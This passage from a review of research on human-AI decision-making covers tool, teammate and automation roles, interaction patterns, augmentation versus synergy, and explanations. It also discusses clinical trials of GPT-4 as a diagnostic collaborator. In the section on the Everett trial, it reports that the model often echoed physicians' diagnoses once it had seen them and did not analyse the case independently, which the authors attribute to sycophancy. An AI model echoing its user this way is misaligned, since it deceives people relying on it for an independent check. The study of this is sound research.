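# AI as teammate or tool: what studies of human-AI decisions in medicine, finance, policing, disaster assessment and logistics show

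## How studies describe the AI's role, the interaction and the outcome

Research on human-AI decision-making examines what happens when a person and an AI system both contribute to a decision, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, whether a bank should lend, where police should patrol or how badly a storm has damaged a house. The field draws on computer science, psychology and management research. In many of its experiments, participants work through a set of cases with help from an AI system, and researchers compare their decisions with those of people who had no such help.

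Researchers disagree about what role the AI should play when mistakes are serious. Some think it should remain a tool used by a professional who is responsible for the decision. Others want a system that reasons alongside the professional and can disagree. A third group argues that on some decisions the person adds mostly error and delay, so the system should decide alone. A study is relevant to this disagreement only if readers can tell what the AI's job was, in what order the person and the AI exchanged information, and what the researchers compared. Researchers use the word "collaboration" for very different arrangements, so it matters how they define it.

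### Tool, teammate and automation

Suppose a baker asks a bank for a loan to open a second shop. The bank has a model that uses past loans to estimate how likely each applicant is to default. It estimates a 30 per cent chance that the baker will default.

A *tool* is an AI system that a person operates and whose output they can use or ignore. The person sets the goals and makes the final judgement. For example, a loan officer considering a baker's application reads the file, looks up the AI's estimate and weighs it much like a credit report. The estimate, 30 per cent in this case, does not depend on the officer's opinion of the baker.

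A *teammate* is an AI system that makes its own assessment of a case, responds to the person's assessment and adapts to that person. Here the officer enters a reason for approving the loan: the baker has just signed a contract to supply a hospital. The system lowers its estimate, but flags that the contract ends before the loan does. It also puts the monthly figures at the top of the screen, because this officer has tended to overlook seasonal dips in income. Responding and adapting in this way make the system a teammate rather than a tool, even though the officer may still have final authority over the decision.

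Under *automation*, the AI's output becomes the decision. People design the arrangement and may audit it later, but nobody judges the individual case. The bank's managers set a limit of 20 per cent last year, and the baker receives a refusal within seconds.

The hospital contract is an example of *private information*, meaning relevant facts that the person has but the AI system was not given. An *override* is when a person replaces the AI's output with a different decision, such as when the officer approves a loan that the model would refuse. *Over-reliance* means following AI advice that is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting AI advice that is right. Both terms describe errors, so an officer who follows the model in every case does not over-rely on it if the model is always right.

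The role people ascribe to a system can differ from the role it plays. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes current decision-support systems as typically non-adaptive, meaning they give everyone the same kind of help in every situation, most commonly a recommendation with an explanation. Such a system is a tool under the definitions above, even if its makers call it a partner. Users' impressions are not enough to establish a system's role either. Rajashekar, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Algorithmic Interaction Using a Large Language Model-Augmented Artificial Intelligence Clinical Decision Support*, tested a risk dashboard, with and without a chat interface, on physicians and medical students who managed simulated cases of internal bleeding. Interviews suggested that participants saw the chat version as a team member. However,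 they used it to confirm first intuitions and to help with borderline decisions, which a good reference work could also do.

Literature reviews differ in how they distinguish AI tools from AI teammates. In *AI as Teammate in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yeh, Cheng and colleagues (2026) coded 37 studies by whether the AI was positioned as a tool or a partner and, separately, by how many people and how many systems worked together. They found support for thinking under both labels, while emotional support was more prominent where the AI was a partner in a distributed team. Readers can therefore infer little from the label alone about what the system contributed to the decision.

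### Interaction patterns

An *interaction pattern* is the order and form in which a person and an AI exchange information. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (Gomez, Cho and colleagues, 2024) reviews 105 papers in which people made complete decisions with AI help, chosen from 3,412 screened after a search of five databases for work from 2013 to June 2023. Some papers tested more than one arrangement, so the review covers 131 sequences of steps, which it sorts into seven patterns and a small remainder. The table describes the patterns in plainer words and applies them to the loan.

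| Pattern | What happens | Sequences (of 131) |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | The officer sees the file and the AI's recommendation together | 67 |
| AI second | The officer records a provisional decision, then sees the recommendation and may revise | 28 |
| Advice on request | The recommendation, or the reasons for it, appear only when the officer asks | 25 |
| Secondary assistance | The AI supplies something relevant, such as a default risk, but no recommendation | 16 |
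| User adjustment | The officer changes the AI's inputs or corrects its output | 9 |
| Hand-over | The officer passes the decision to the AI, or the AI passes it to the officer | 9 |
| Dialogue | The AI asks for information over several rounds, then recommends | 6 |

One sequence can contain several patterns, so the pattern counts add up to more than 131. Simple arrangements were by far the most common. The AI went first in about half of all sequences, and in four-fifths of those it showed supporting information, such as an explanation or a confidence score, next to its answer. In healthcare, Gomez and colleagues counted fourteen AI-first sequences, one dialogue and one hand-over. Finance and business were a little more varied, with six AI-first sequences, three hand-overs and two dialogues.

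The search ended in June 2023, before most experiments with chat-based language models, so dialogue is presumably more common now. In this taxonomy, however, the system leads the dialogue. It asks questions until it has the information it needs and then presents its answer, rather than debating the case as a colleague would. The participants also matter when applying these counts to high-stakes decisions, because 60 of the 108 tasks were given to non-experts, and in 39 the "AI" was a simulation or a hidden human operator.

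The order of steps affects what researchers can learn from a study. If the recommendation appears with the file, an officer who agrees with it may have followed it or reached the same answer independently, and researchers can't tell which from the data. If the officer answers before seeing the recommendation, the study records that first answer and any later change. Gomez and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the pattern's popularity among researchers. However, people may defend what they have already written down. In one clinical imaging study that the review cites, participants rarely revised a provisional diagnosis when the AI disagreed. In AI-first designs, the risk is instead that the recommendation anchors the person's later thinking.

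Hand-over covers quite different arrangements. In some experiments people gave a decision to the AI without seeing its answer and could not supervise it later; in others the AI allocated the decisions. In *deferral*, the AI decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. A bank might let the model approve every applicant below 5 per cent risk, refuse every applicant above 60 per cent, and send the rest, including the baker, to an officer. In *joint examination*, a person and the AI work together on a case that neither can settle confidently alone. The officer and the system would go through the baker's accounts together, each checking the other's reading. In plain deferral, the officer handles the difficult applications alone, although a second view might help most with those.

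### Three baselines

Whether an arrangement "works" depends on what it is compared with. A study can measure three performances on the same cases: the person alone (H), the AI alone (A) and the two together (T). *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, uses these to define two standards. *Augmentation* means that the person with AI does better than the person alone, or T > H. *Synergy*, which many papers call complementarity, means that the person with AI does better than either alone, or T > max(H, A).

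Two tasks from one of the pooled studies show how far the standards can diverge. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with an AI, but the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. This is a large augmentation but not synergy, because the pair scored four points lower than the AI alone. In a bird identification task with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, so the pair outperformed both people alone and the AI alone.

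The relevant standard depends on the available options. Vaccaro and colleagues note that augmentation is sensible to measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. The choice is then between a professional with the system and one without it. A lender that may legally use an officer, a model or both needs to know about synergy, because an augmentation result doesn't show whether to keep the officer.

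Synergy is also harder to reach because people must know when to trust which answer, or the exchange must produce an answer that neither had at the start. If people choose between their own answer and the AI's with no sense of which is right in the case at hand, and keep their own in a fraction *w* of cases, joint accuracy is *w*H + (1 − *w*)A, where H and A are the accuracies of the human and the AI alone. This weighted average can never exceed the higher of the two. The hotel result lies between the two solo scores, as blind choice would predict, but the bird result falls outside that range.

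Leaving out the AI-alone baseline can change what a study appears to show. In the randomised trial *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), physicians with access to a language model did not reason significantly better than physicians with conventional resources. The model alone outperformed both groups, which suggests that the problem was how physicians used it. Without that baseline, readers might have concluded that the model had little to offer.

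Few experiments also measure how the AI performs alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated update restricted to generative AI, collected 1,955 effect sizes (standardised differences in performance) that compare people with and without AI. Only 171 of them, under 9 per cent, came with a score for the AI alone. In that subset, people working with AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone, human or AI. *AutoAnalysis* cautions that these experiments may differ systematically from the rest.

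### Decision quality, reliance and reported experience

Even studies with the right baselines measure different outcomes. Gomez and colleagues separate objective measures, which come from behaviour, from subjective ones, which come from what participants report. Accuracy, error rates and decision time are objective. Researchers use questionnaires to measure trust, usability, satisfaction, confidence and mental workload. Experiments often use both kinds of measure, partly because it is informative when they disagree. For example, people can feel that a system helped them when their answers got worse.

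Reliance falls between these categories because researchers may ask about it or observe it. When people answer before seeing the AI's advice, a common behavioural measure is the weight of advice, which is how far they move towards the advice as a share of the distance between it and their first answer. An officer who starts at 10 per cent risk, sees the model's estimate of 30 and settles on 15 has moved a quarter of the way, a weight of 0.25. Weight of advice and agreement rates both show influence, but researchers need to know the correct answer to tell whether that influence amounts to over-reliance or under-reliance.

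High-stakes decisions often have no known correct answer. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to set radiotherapy doses for past cancer patients, first unaided and then with an AI recommendation. The clinicians changed about half of their decisions, and they moved closer to the recommendations they trusted more. Each patient had received only one course of treatment, so nobody could know how another dose would have turned out, and the researchers had to score the changes on estimated outcomes. Lending has a milder version of the problem, since a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

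Studies should also report time and workload separately. A system that halves an officer's reading time may be worth having even if accuracy doesn't change, while one that adds two points of accuracy may be too slow for an emergency ward. Neither result amounts to better judgement, nor does a positive answer on a trust questionnaire.

### The review by Samu and colleagues

*AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, January 2026) reviews 24 works from 2023 to 2025 and concludes that current AI remains largely a passive tool. It groups the literature under interface design, trust and explanation, frameworks for human-AI teams, and healthcare. A table lists each study's decision context, AI role, interaction pattern and core finding.

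The table is useful for finding studies but a weak basis for counting them. Samu and colleagues give no search terms or selection rules, and coverage is uneven. Policing, disaster assessment and logistics have one study each, while other rows concern wildlife identification and income prediction. They acknowledge that their reading of "tool" and "teammate" involves "subjective judgments". No entry in the role column uses either word, so readers must decide which one fits phrases such as "recommendation support" or "risk analysis aid". The pattern column is even less precise. For one study of medical diagnosis the entry is "causal dominance assessment", which is a way of analysing data and does not show whether the doctor or the AI went first.

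Some attributions are wrong. At least four of the 24 rows, all of them medical, carry the names of people who did not write the paper:

- "Zhang et al., 2023" is the work of Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, with their co-authors. It reports how 24 intensive-care clinicians responded to treatment advice for sepsis.
- "Wang et al., 2024" is the internal bleeding simulation by Rajashekar and colleagues.
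- "Chen et al., 2025a" is a system for reducing bias in medical image classification, which Shi, Shao and colleagues presented in *MEDebiaser* (2025).
- "Li et al., 2024" is the radiotherapy study by Niraula and colleagues, which appeared in January 2025.

The summaries of the sepsis and bleeding studies are broadly fair despite the wrong names. The radiotherapy row has a more serious error. Its stated core finding is that trust evolved across repeated use, but Niraula and colleagues did not follow trust over time. They designed their exercise to take no more than an hour and asked for trust ratings on individual recommendations.

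That study was short, which is typical. Samu and colleagues list as a limitation that much of the work they reviewed consists of short user studies or controlled experiments. For example, one experiment on decisions under time pressure used logic puzzles presented as medical prescriptions. The logistics study is an exception because it draws on interviews with planners who had worked with an AI system over a long period.

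The table contains little evidence on synergy, that is, whether people and AI together do better than either alone. Thirteen of its 24 core findings concern trust or reliance, and only one, from a framework for high-risk classification, compares collaboration with automation. The table also has no column for baselines. The accompanying text mentions a few more comparisons with AI alone, including an income-prediction experiment in which feedback on people's confidence raised joint accuracy above that of either people or the AI alone. Many of the other studies measured something else. The logistics interviews, for example, can help explain why planners came to trust a system, but they can't show synergy because they don't include scores for the planners alone, the system alone and the two together.

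## The case for AI as a tool that people direct

The idea that computers should extend people's abilities while people stay in charge goes back to the early 1960s. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed a programme for "augmenting human intellect", which *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes as a structured plan to help people understand and solve complex problems. The best-known advocate of the tool view today is Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. In 1997 he debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who wanted software agents that would take the initiative because they knew their users' interests, while he wanted software that users could understand and control. In *Human Centered AI* (2021), he expects future systems to be "supertools" rather than teammates, partners or collaborators.

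A supertool can still do much of the work. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, treats human control and computer automation as separate quantities, so a designer can aim for high levels of both. A digital camera contains a lot of AI, but the photographer still decides what picture to take. Similarly, a bank could give its loan officer a screen for changing the size or length of the baker's loan and seeing how the estimated risk of default changes before choosing the terms. The framework also allows for situations that need full human control or full computer control.

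The view of AI as a tool is a minority position in human factors, the study of how people work with technology. McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, names Mica Endsley and Nancy Cooke as supporters of the teammate view, and describes a third group that rejects both labels and studies how the whole team performs. The debate continues in *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a set of essays by Naikar, Hoffman, Roth, Klein, Militello and Dominguez.

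### Responsibility, prediction and trust

The argument for treating AI as a tool starts from responsibility. If the bank treats the baker unfairly, a person has to answer for it, because a model can't. Shneiderman infers that people who depend on automation must be able to anticipate what it will do, because they are responsible for the outcome. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), which sets out design principles in the same tradition, also insists that people stay accountable, and asks organisations to assign responsibility clearly at each stage, from developing a system to monitoring its use.

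However, the need for a responsible person doesn't rule out treating AI as a teammate. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) models human-AI teams on people who work with animals. The human "handler" treats the system as a teammate but gives the orders and bears responsibility for what the team does. The proposal is awkward, though, because handlers are supposed to view the system as an agent they collaborate with while understanding that it is not one.

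People can only control a system if they can predict what it will do. Shneiderman therefore favours "direct manipulation", in which the screen shows the available objects and actions and the user sees the effect of each choice. An adaptive teammate is harder to predict. Suppose the bank's system lowers its estimate when an officer mentions the hospital contract. If one officer mentions it and another doesn't, they will get different estimates for the baker's business, and neither can easily tell how much their wording contributed.

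Shneiderman's examples only partly support this step. They include stock market flash crashes and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which are evidence against poorly supervised automation rather than against systems that discuss a case with someone. McCarthy reports that critics also find the favourable examples, such as cameras and GPS devices, too simple to represent complex mental work. A photographer can see a bad picture immediately and take another, while a bank may wait years to learn that a loan was a mistake.

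The last step in the argument is that human-like behaviour leads people to trust a system more than its performance justifies. In Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni makes the related point that it is a mistake to anthropomorphise AI by calling it a partner. The psychology research that McCarthy reviews gives the argument some support. Reeves and Nass showed in 1996 that people are polite even to very basic computer interfaces. In 2010 Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley found that people more inclined to see human qualities in things were also more likely to trust a non-human entity.

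These findings show that human-like qualities can lead people to trust a system, but not that people trust it more than they should. The label may also matter less than the system's behaviour. Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?* reports that recent work by the psychologist Alexandra Harris-Watson suggests the word "teammate" may make people less willing to work with AI. McCarthy's design advice is the opposite of Shneiderman's. McCarthy argues that designers should plan for users to treat these systems as teammates, since they will do so with little prompting.

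The disagreement matters more with chat-based language models. Shneiderman (2026), in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, argues that AI is "just a tool (or a supertool)" and proposes adding a control panel to ChatGPT so that users can see and select goals, styles and formats instead of thinking of them themselves. The information scientist Chirag Shah replied that "just a tool" correctly describes what AI is but may understate the practical stakes because AI, unlike a hammer, can change what its users believe they know and obscure who is accountable. Shah thought "supertool" captured this better.

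### Fluent interfaces and context-aware tools

Samu and colleagues call the trust problem a "fluency trap". They conclude that fluent interfaces make AI seem like a teammate without making it as reliable as one, while context-aware tools have worked better in healthcare and logistics. They propose making AI a more active teammate, even though these conclusions seem to favor the tool view.

The studies they cite support the point about fluency fairly well. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues on meal planning for diabetes, written explanations made the AI seem more reliable but did not stop participants from following wrong advice. In an experiment on loan decisions, conversational explanations raised trust and increased over-reliance.

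There is much less evidence that tools work better. In a study of medical image registration, which aligns scans with each other, Cho and colleagues found that people made better judgements with AI support than without it, even though their trust did not rise. This is augmentation, but the comparison was with unaided people, so it can't show that a tool outperforms a teammate. The logistics interviews did not measure performance.

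A study of text analysis comes closer to the right comparison. Kang and colleagues tested ThemeViz, which combines a language model with structured visual overviews to help researchers find themes in texts. It reduced mental workload and supported the work better than a chat interface did. This result favours Shneiderman's control panels over conversation, but sorting interview material is very different from treating a patient, and a lower workload does not show that people make better decisions.

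Healthcare has a prominent success with an AI tool. *Enhancing Intuitive Decision-Making and Reliance Through Human–AI Collaboration* (2025), a review of 84 studies, describes TREWS, which alerts hospital staff to patients at risk of sepsis. Deaths were 18.7 per cent lower, in adjusted relative terms, when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours than when they did not. Both groups of patients had the alert system, so the figure shows an association between prompt responses and survival, but doesn't measure the tool's own effect or compare it with an AI teammate.

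### Explanations that a person can check

People who direct a tool need a way to tell when its output is wrong. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes radiologists who lacked one. They did no better on average with access to AI predictions, because they often overrode the AI when it was confident and followed it when it was uncertain. Explanations are the usual remedy. Shneiderman supports them, but prefers controls that make the process clear enough that users don't need an explanation.

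*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Faithfulness to the model's reasoning matters little for this purpose, though it may help engineers find faults in the model.

Their main example is a maze. An AI reports that there is a route to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can either believe it or solve the maze themselves. If the AI highlights its route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than searching. If the line does cross a wall, the person still doesn't know whether another route exists.

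Some invented numbers show why this can produce synergy. Suppose every maze has a route, the AI finds it in 70 per cent of cases, and people working alone find it in 80 per cent. If they can check the AI's routes perfectly, they accept the correct 70 per cent and solve the rest themselves. With A for the AI's accuracy and *h* for people's accuracy on the mazes that the AI got wrong, joint accuracy is:

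T = A + (1 − A)*h*

If *h* is also 80 per cent, the pair gets 94 per cent right, well above what either gets alone. Even if the AI fails mainly on hard mazes, the pair beats unaided people as long as *h* is above one third. An AI that is worse than the person can therefore be valuable, provided its mistakes are easy to spot.

A loan officer can't check the model's answer this way. A typical explanation lists the features that most influenced the model, such as the baker's uneven monthly income. It shows the officer why the estimate was high, but nobody can verify yet whether the baker will default. The explanation may still expose a mistake, such as a misread account, and Fok and Weld accept that verification is a matter of degree.

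They compared their theory with 29 results from published experiments:

| Did the explanation allow checking? | Did people and AI achieve synergy? | Results |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but recommendations and confidence scores without explanations achieved it too | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

The pattern is striking, but it is not an independent test, because Fok and Weld classified which explanations allowed checking after the experiments' results had been published. All five successes involved mazes or question answering. The tasks without checkable explanations included lending, pretrial detention, fraud detection and sepsis treatment, so checkable explanations seem least available for the decisions that matter most to this report. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone also found no clear average benefit from explanations.

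Experiments that vary how much effort it takes to check an AI's advice provide better evidence. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies in which 731 people worked through mazes with a simulated AI. The first study, with 340 participants, compared predictions alone with predictions plus explanations. Explanations made no difference to over-reliance (following wrong advice) on easy mazes, but reduced it on harder ones.

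Two further studies varied how hard the explanations were to understand, and the easier ones reduced over-reliance more. In a fourth, with 114 participants, over-reliance fell as the payment for correct answers rose. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the likely benefit. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, they will sometimes skip the check. The mazes make this mechanism easy to isolate, but they always have a correct answer that a participant can see.

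This account may also explain why studies disagree about visual highlights. *Enhancing Intuitive Decision-Making and Reliance Through Human–AI Collaboration* finds that simple highlights prevent over-reliance better than complex or interactive displays, but in the meal-planning experiment, simple visual explanations encouraged people to accept the AI's suggestions passively. A highlighted path lets someone check the solution to a maze, while highlighted words in a suspicious hotel review only show what influenced the model. In disaster assessment, explanations of building damage reduced over-reliance only when they pointed to the right part of the image.

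Designers can also force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see an explanation. In earlier work that Vasconcelos and colleagues review, such measures made people rely less on the AI's wrong predictions, but also less on its correct ones. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so user satisfaction can be a misleading measure of how well a tool works.

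Explanations of AI advice may be more useful to groups than to individuals. De Brito Duarte and colleagues (2025) asked people to classify mushrooms with AI advice, either individually or in groups. According to Samu and colleagues, explanations helped groups avoid following incorrect advice and improved their final accuracy, while individuals benefited less. The groups took longer, and the explanations did not make them less likely to reject correct advice. Samu and colleagues do not report effect sizes, so it is hard to say whether the gain was worth the extra time.

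The result fits the verifiability argument if discussion makes an explanation easier to check. One group member may notice a feature the others missed and be able to show it to them. Psychologists who study groups have long used a similar idea, "demonstrability", for problems on which a person with the right answer can convince the rest. This would be a reason for a bank to send some difficult applications to a small committee, even if the AI remained an ordinary tool.

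### What a passive tool leaves to the person

Supporters of AI teammates reply that a passive tool leaves the person to notice every error. Suppose the bank's model gives a sound recommendation on 95 of every 100 applications. An officer who wants to catch the other five has to examine all 100, with little reason to expect a problem in any particular one. If each check takes nearly as long as an unaided decision, a careful officer saves little time by using the tool, and one who checks less carefully has little protection against its errors.

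A passive tool also can't point out mistakes in the officer's reasoning, because it is never given that reasoning. For example, the officer may approve the baker's loan because of the hospital contract without noticing that the contract ends before the loan does.

Some researchers want AI systems to be more active while people keep authority over them. In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz propose a collaborator that works under human guidance "rather than as a mere tool". *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* combines an adaptive AI collaborator with a person who sets the goals and makes the final decision. The evidence on verifiability is compatible with this approach, since two of the five successful results in Fok and Weld's comparison used interactive explanations.

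Shneiderman, who defends AI as a tool, proposes a safeguard that does not depend on constant vigilance. He wants AI systems to keep activity logs, like aircraft flight recorders, so that organisations can study failures and near misses and improve the design. A bank that did this might discover that its officers often overlook contract dates, and add an automatic warning. The warning would protect later applicants, and officers would know when to expect it. It would not have helped with the baker's application, because nobody had yet thought to look for that mistake.

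## The case for AI as a teammate

Supporters of AI teammates want the system to catch mistakes that the person has no reason to look for, such as the loan officer overlooking the baker's hospital contract. The officer could also correct the system's estimate if it ignores the contract. Supporters hope the two together will reach better decisions than either would alone.

### What a teammate needs

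Samu and colleagues argue that AI will become an active teammate only if it adapts to the context, shares an understanding of the task with the person and can negotiate who has authority. A teammate also needs its own judgement, because a system that repeats its partner's opinion adds nothing.

Independent judgement matters most when the AI acts as a check on the person. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader in medicine improves safety only if it does not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. In an invented example, a physician diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly and an AI diagnoses 90. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 2 patients, so a pair that always chose the better answer would get about 98 right. If all ten of the AI's errors fall among the physician's twenty, the pair can get at most 90 right, the same as the AI alone.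 Many existing systems are independent in a basic sense, because they see only the case file and can't copy the person's opinion. Their errors may still coincide with the person's if the same cases are hard for both.

Shared understanding means that both sides know what they are trying to decide and what the other knows. Research on human-AI teams borrows from work on "team situation awareness", the extent to which each member has the information needed for their part of the job. The loan officer, for example, should know that the system has seen the baker's accounts but not the contract. Existing systems only partly meet this requirement. Some can list the points on which person and AI disagree, but users of ThemeViz, the text-analysis system described earlier, still saw it as a tool. Samu and colleagues attribute this to its limited agency and one-directional interaction.

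Adaptation is rarer, and most of the evidence for it comes from experiments. Rarer still is negotiable authority, where the right to decide can move between person and AI as a case develops. The officer might let the system handle routine renewals, and the system might hand one back because it could not interpret a new contract. Deferral is similar, but the bank sets the thresholds in advance and neither side can question them during a case. The person made the final decision in all the experiments described below, so they don't show whether negotiable authority helps.

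Teams also need someone to divide the work, repair trust after a failure and keep people's skills from fading. Hour-long experiments can't show much about any of this.

### The trial by Everett and colleagues

In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested a system designed for independent judgement and shared understanding. They customised GPT-4 with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, without training it further. They instructed it to analyse each case independently, compare its diagnoses with the physician's, criticise both and invite discussion. Programs have critiqued physicians' plans since at least 1983, but a language model can do so in ordinary conversation.

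Seventy US-licensed physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Other physicians graded the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing who or what had produced them. A score of 75 per cent therefore means three-quarters of the available points, not three-quarters of patients correctly diagnosed.

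Everett and colleagues randomly assigned physicians to use the AI either first or second. The AI-first group saw the system's analysis before answering. The AI-second group answered using conventional resources, such as Google or the medical reference work UpToDate, then pasted their answers into the system along with the case. After reading its analysis, they kept or revised their answers.

| Condition | Whose answers | Cases | Mean score |
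|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | First answers of the 43 physicians in the AI-second group | 146 | 75% |
| AI second | Final answers of the same 43 physicians | 146 | 82% |
| AI first | 27 other physicians | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | A sample of the AI's own analyses from the AI-first group | 30 | 87% |

The trial had no separate group with conventional resources. The 75 per cent baseline in the table is the AI-second group's score before they saw the AI's analysis. Their gain of 6.8 points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.0 to 9.6) therefore combines the effects of the AI and of a second look at the case. A group that reviewed its answers without AI would have separated the two. The gain of 9.9 points for AI first (4.7 to 15) avoids this problem, but it compares different physicians. The baseline looks plausible, since physicians with conventional resources scored a median of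 74 per cent on the same cases in an earlier trial.

The paper gives the AI's solo score as 90 per cent in the abstract and 87 per cent in the results. The abstract most likely uses a median and the results a mean, since the discussion gives a median of 89.5 per cent, but the paper does not confirm this. The physicians' scores are means, so 87 per cent is the fairer comparison. Both figures are based on only 30 answers, five for each case. The AI also listed seven next steps without ranking them, and the graders counted the first three, which may not have been its best.

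The order of the two opinions made no significant difference to the overall score. Scores were 3.0 points higher when the AI's opinion came first, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6, but Everett and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a ten-point gap, so it could easily miss a smaller one. Putting the AI first did raise scores by 8.9 per cent on what they call clinically actionable decisions (the final diagnosis and next steps). *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also compared bringing the AI in during the physician's reasoning with bringing it in afterwards, and accuracy rose substantially both ways. Physicians who started with a wrong diagnosis corrected it in 35 to 47 per cent of cases, although some who had started with the right one switched to a wrong suggestion.

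Everett and colleagues also found losses. In the AI-second group, actionable scores rose in 52 of the 146 cases and fell in 12 (8 per cent), with 11 falling by one point on a four-point scale and one falling by two. (The paper also counts 83 unchanged cases, which brings the total to 147, so one of the counts must be slightly off.) Improvements outnumbered losses by more than four to one, but the scores don't show how serious the losses would have been for patients. They also don't show whether the AI's advice was wrong in those cases, so some of the falls may not be due to over-reliance.

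### When the AI echoes the physician

The AI often failed to reach an independent judgement when it went second. It had instructions to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but the person running the sessions noticed signs in the transcripts that it was not doing so. Everett and colleagues then compared 29 of the AI's analyses from each group with the first answers of physicians in the AI-second group. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when it had seen the physician's answers, and in 3 per cent when it had analysed the same patient without seeing any answers. For next steps, the rates of complete overlap were 52 per cent and 24 per cent.

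Everett and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, and it covers only two of the six patients. They also used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether two phrases meant the same thing. Still, a gap of 14 cases to 1 is hard to attribute to chance. Everett and colleagues link the gap to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which can develop when training rewards answers people prefer.

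An AI that repeats the physician's diagnosis is worse than no second opinion if the physician believes the AI reached it independently, because a physician who is wrong might then stop looking. Designers could prevent this by withholding the physician's answers from the model until it has produced its own. The physician could still go first, and the system would no longer depend on the model to follow an instruction. The comparison step was also unreliable. The system left out the joint analysis in about 10 per cent of AI-second cases.

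### Teamwork or only augmentation?

Physicians in the trial scored higher with the AI than without it, which shows augmentation. Neither group scored higher than the AI alone, so the trial does not show synergy. The differences from the AI's score were not statistically significant, so physicians with the AI may still perform slightly better or worse than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) interprets the trial the same way.

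An ordinary tool can also augment people's work, so it remains unclear whether teamwork produced the gain. The main evidence that it did is the contrast with *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues. That trial used the same six cases and scoring, but gave 25 of its 50 physicians plain access to GPT-4 through ChatGPT. Their median score was 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for physicians with conventional resources only. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

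GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 per cent in the 2024 trial, close to the 89.5 per cent in the 2026 trial. Everett and colleagues conclude that the better result in their trial came from tailoring the system to collaboration, since the underlying model had not improved. This is plausible, but the trials also differed in other ways. In the 2024 trial, 16 per cent of physicians used language models at least weekly, while 39 per cent of those in the 2026 trial used generative AI that often. Everett and colleagues also showed participants how to paste the whole case into the system, so the AI had the full facts. Goh and colleagues suggested poor prompting as one reason for their result, but did not test this.

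Plain access to GPT-4 has also helped physicians with managing patients, as opposed to diagnosing them. In the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked on five management cases, and half of the physicians used ordinary GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that this half scored 6.5 points higher (2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. The gain is almost the same as in Everett and colleagues' AI-second group, even though GPT-4 was not set up as a teammate in this trial.

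Details of the 2026 trial raise further doubts about how much the teamwork contributed. Physicians in the AI-first group could choose whether to open the comparison of the two opinions, and they scored at least as well as the AI-second group. In the AI-second group, 14 of the 43 physicians entered nothing beyond the required material. All 14 still changed their answers, so they learned something from the AI's analysis or critique, but they did not discuss the case with it. Nearly everyone said the collaboration was valuable, but testing this would require a group that received the same analysis from the same model without the comparison or the critique.

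Studies that use written cases may also understate what a human teammate contributes. The physician and the AI had the same facts, so neither could offer information the other lacked. A physician who had examined the patient might have more to add.

Both trials used GPT-4-era models, with data from late 2023 and from the winter of 2024–25. Current models are much stronger, so the scores for AI alone are out of date. A stronger model would raise the score a physician and AI together have to beat, and might also be better at keeping its analysis separate from the physician's.

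### Timing advice under pressure

Everett and colleagues' system did not learn about its user. Other researchers have studied three ways to tailor the help to the person or situation, though with online participants rather than professionals.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) looked at when advice should appear. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying rules about symptoms. An AI that was 70 per cent accurate recommended a medicine and gave a reason, either alongside the puzzle or after the participant's first answer. In the main experiment, some of the 316 participants worked against on-screen timers and the others had none.

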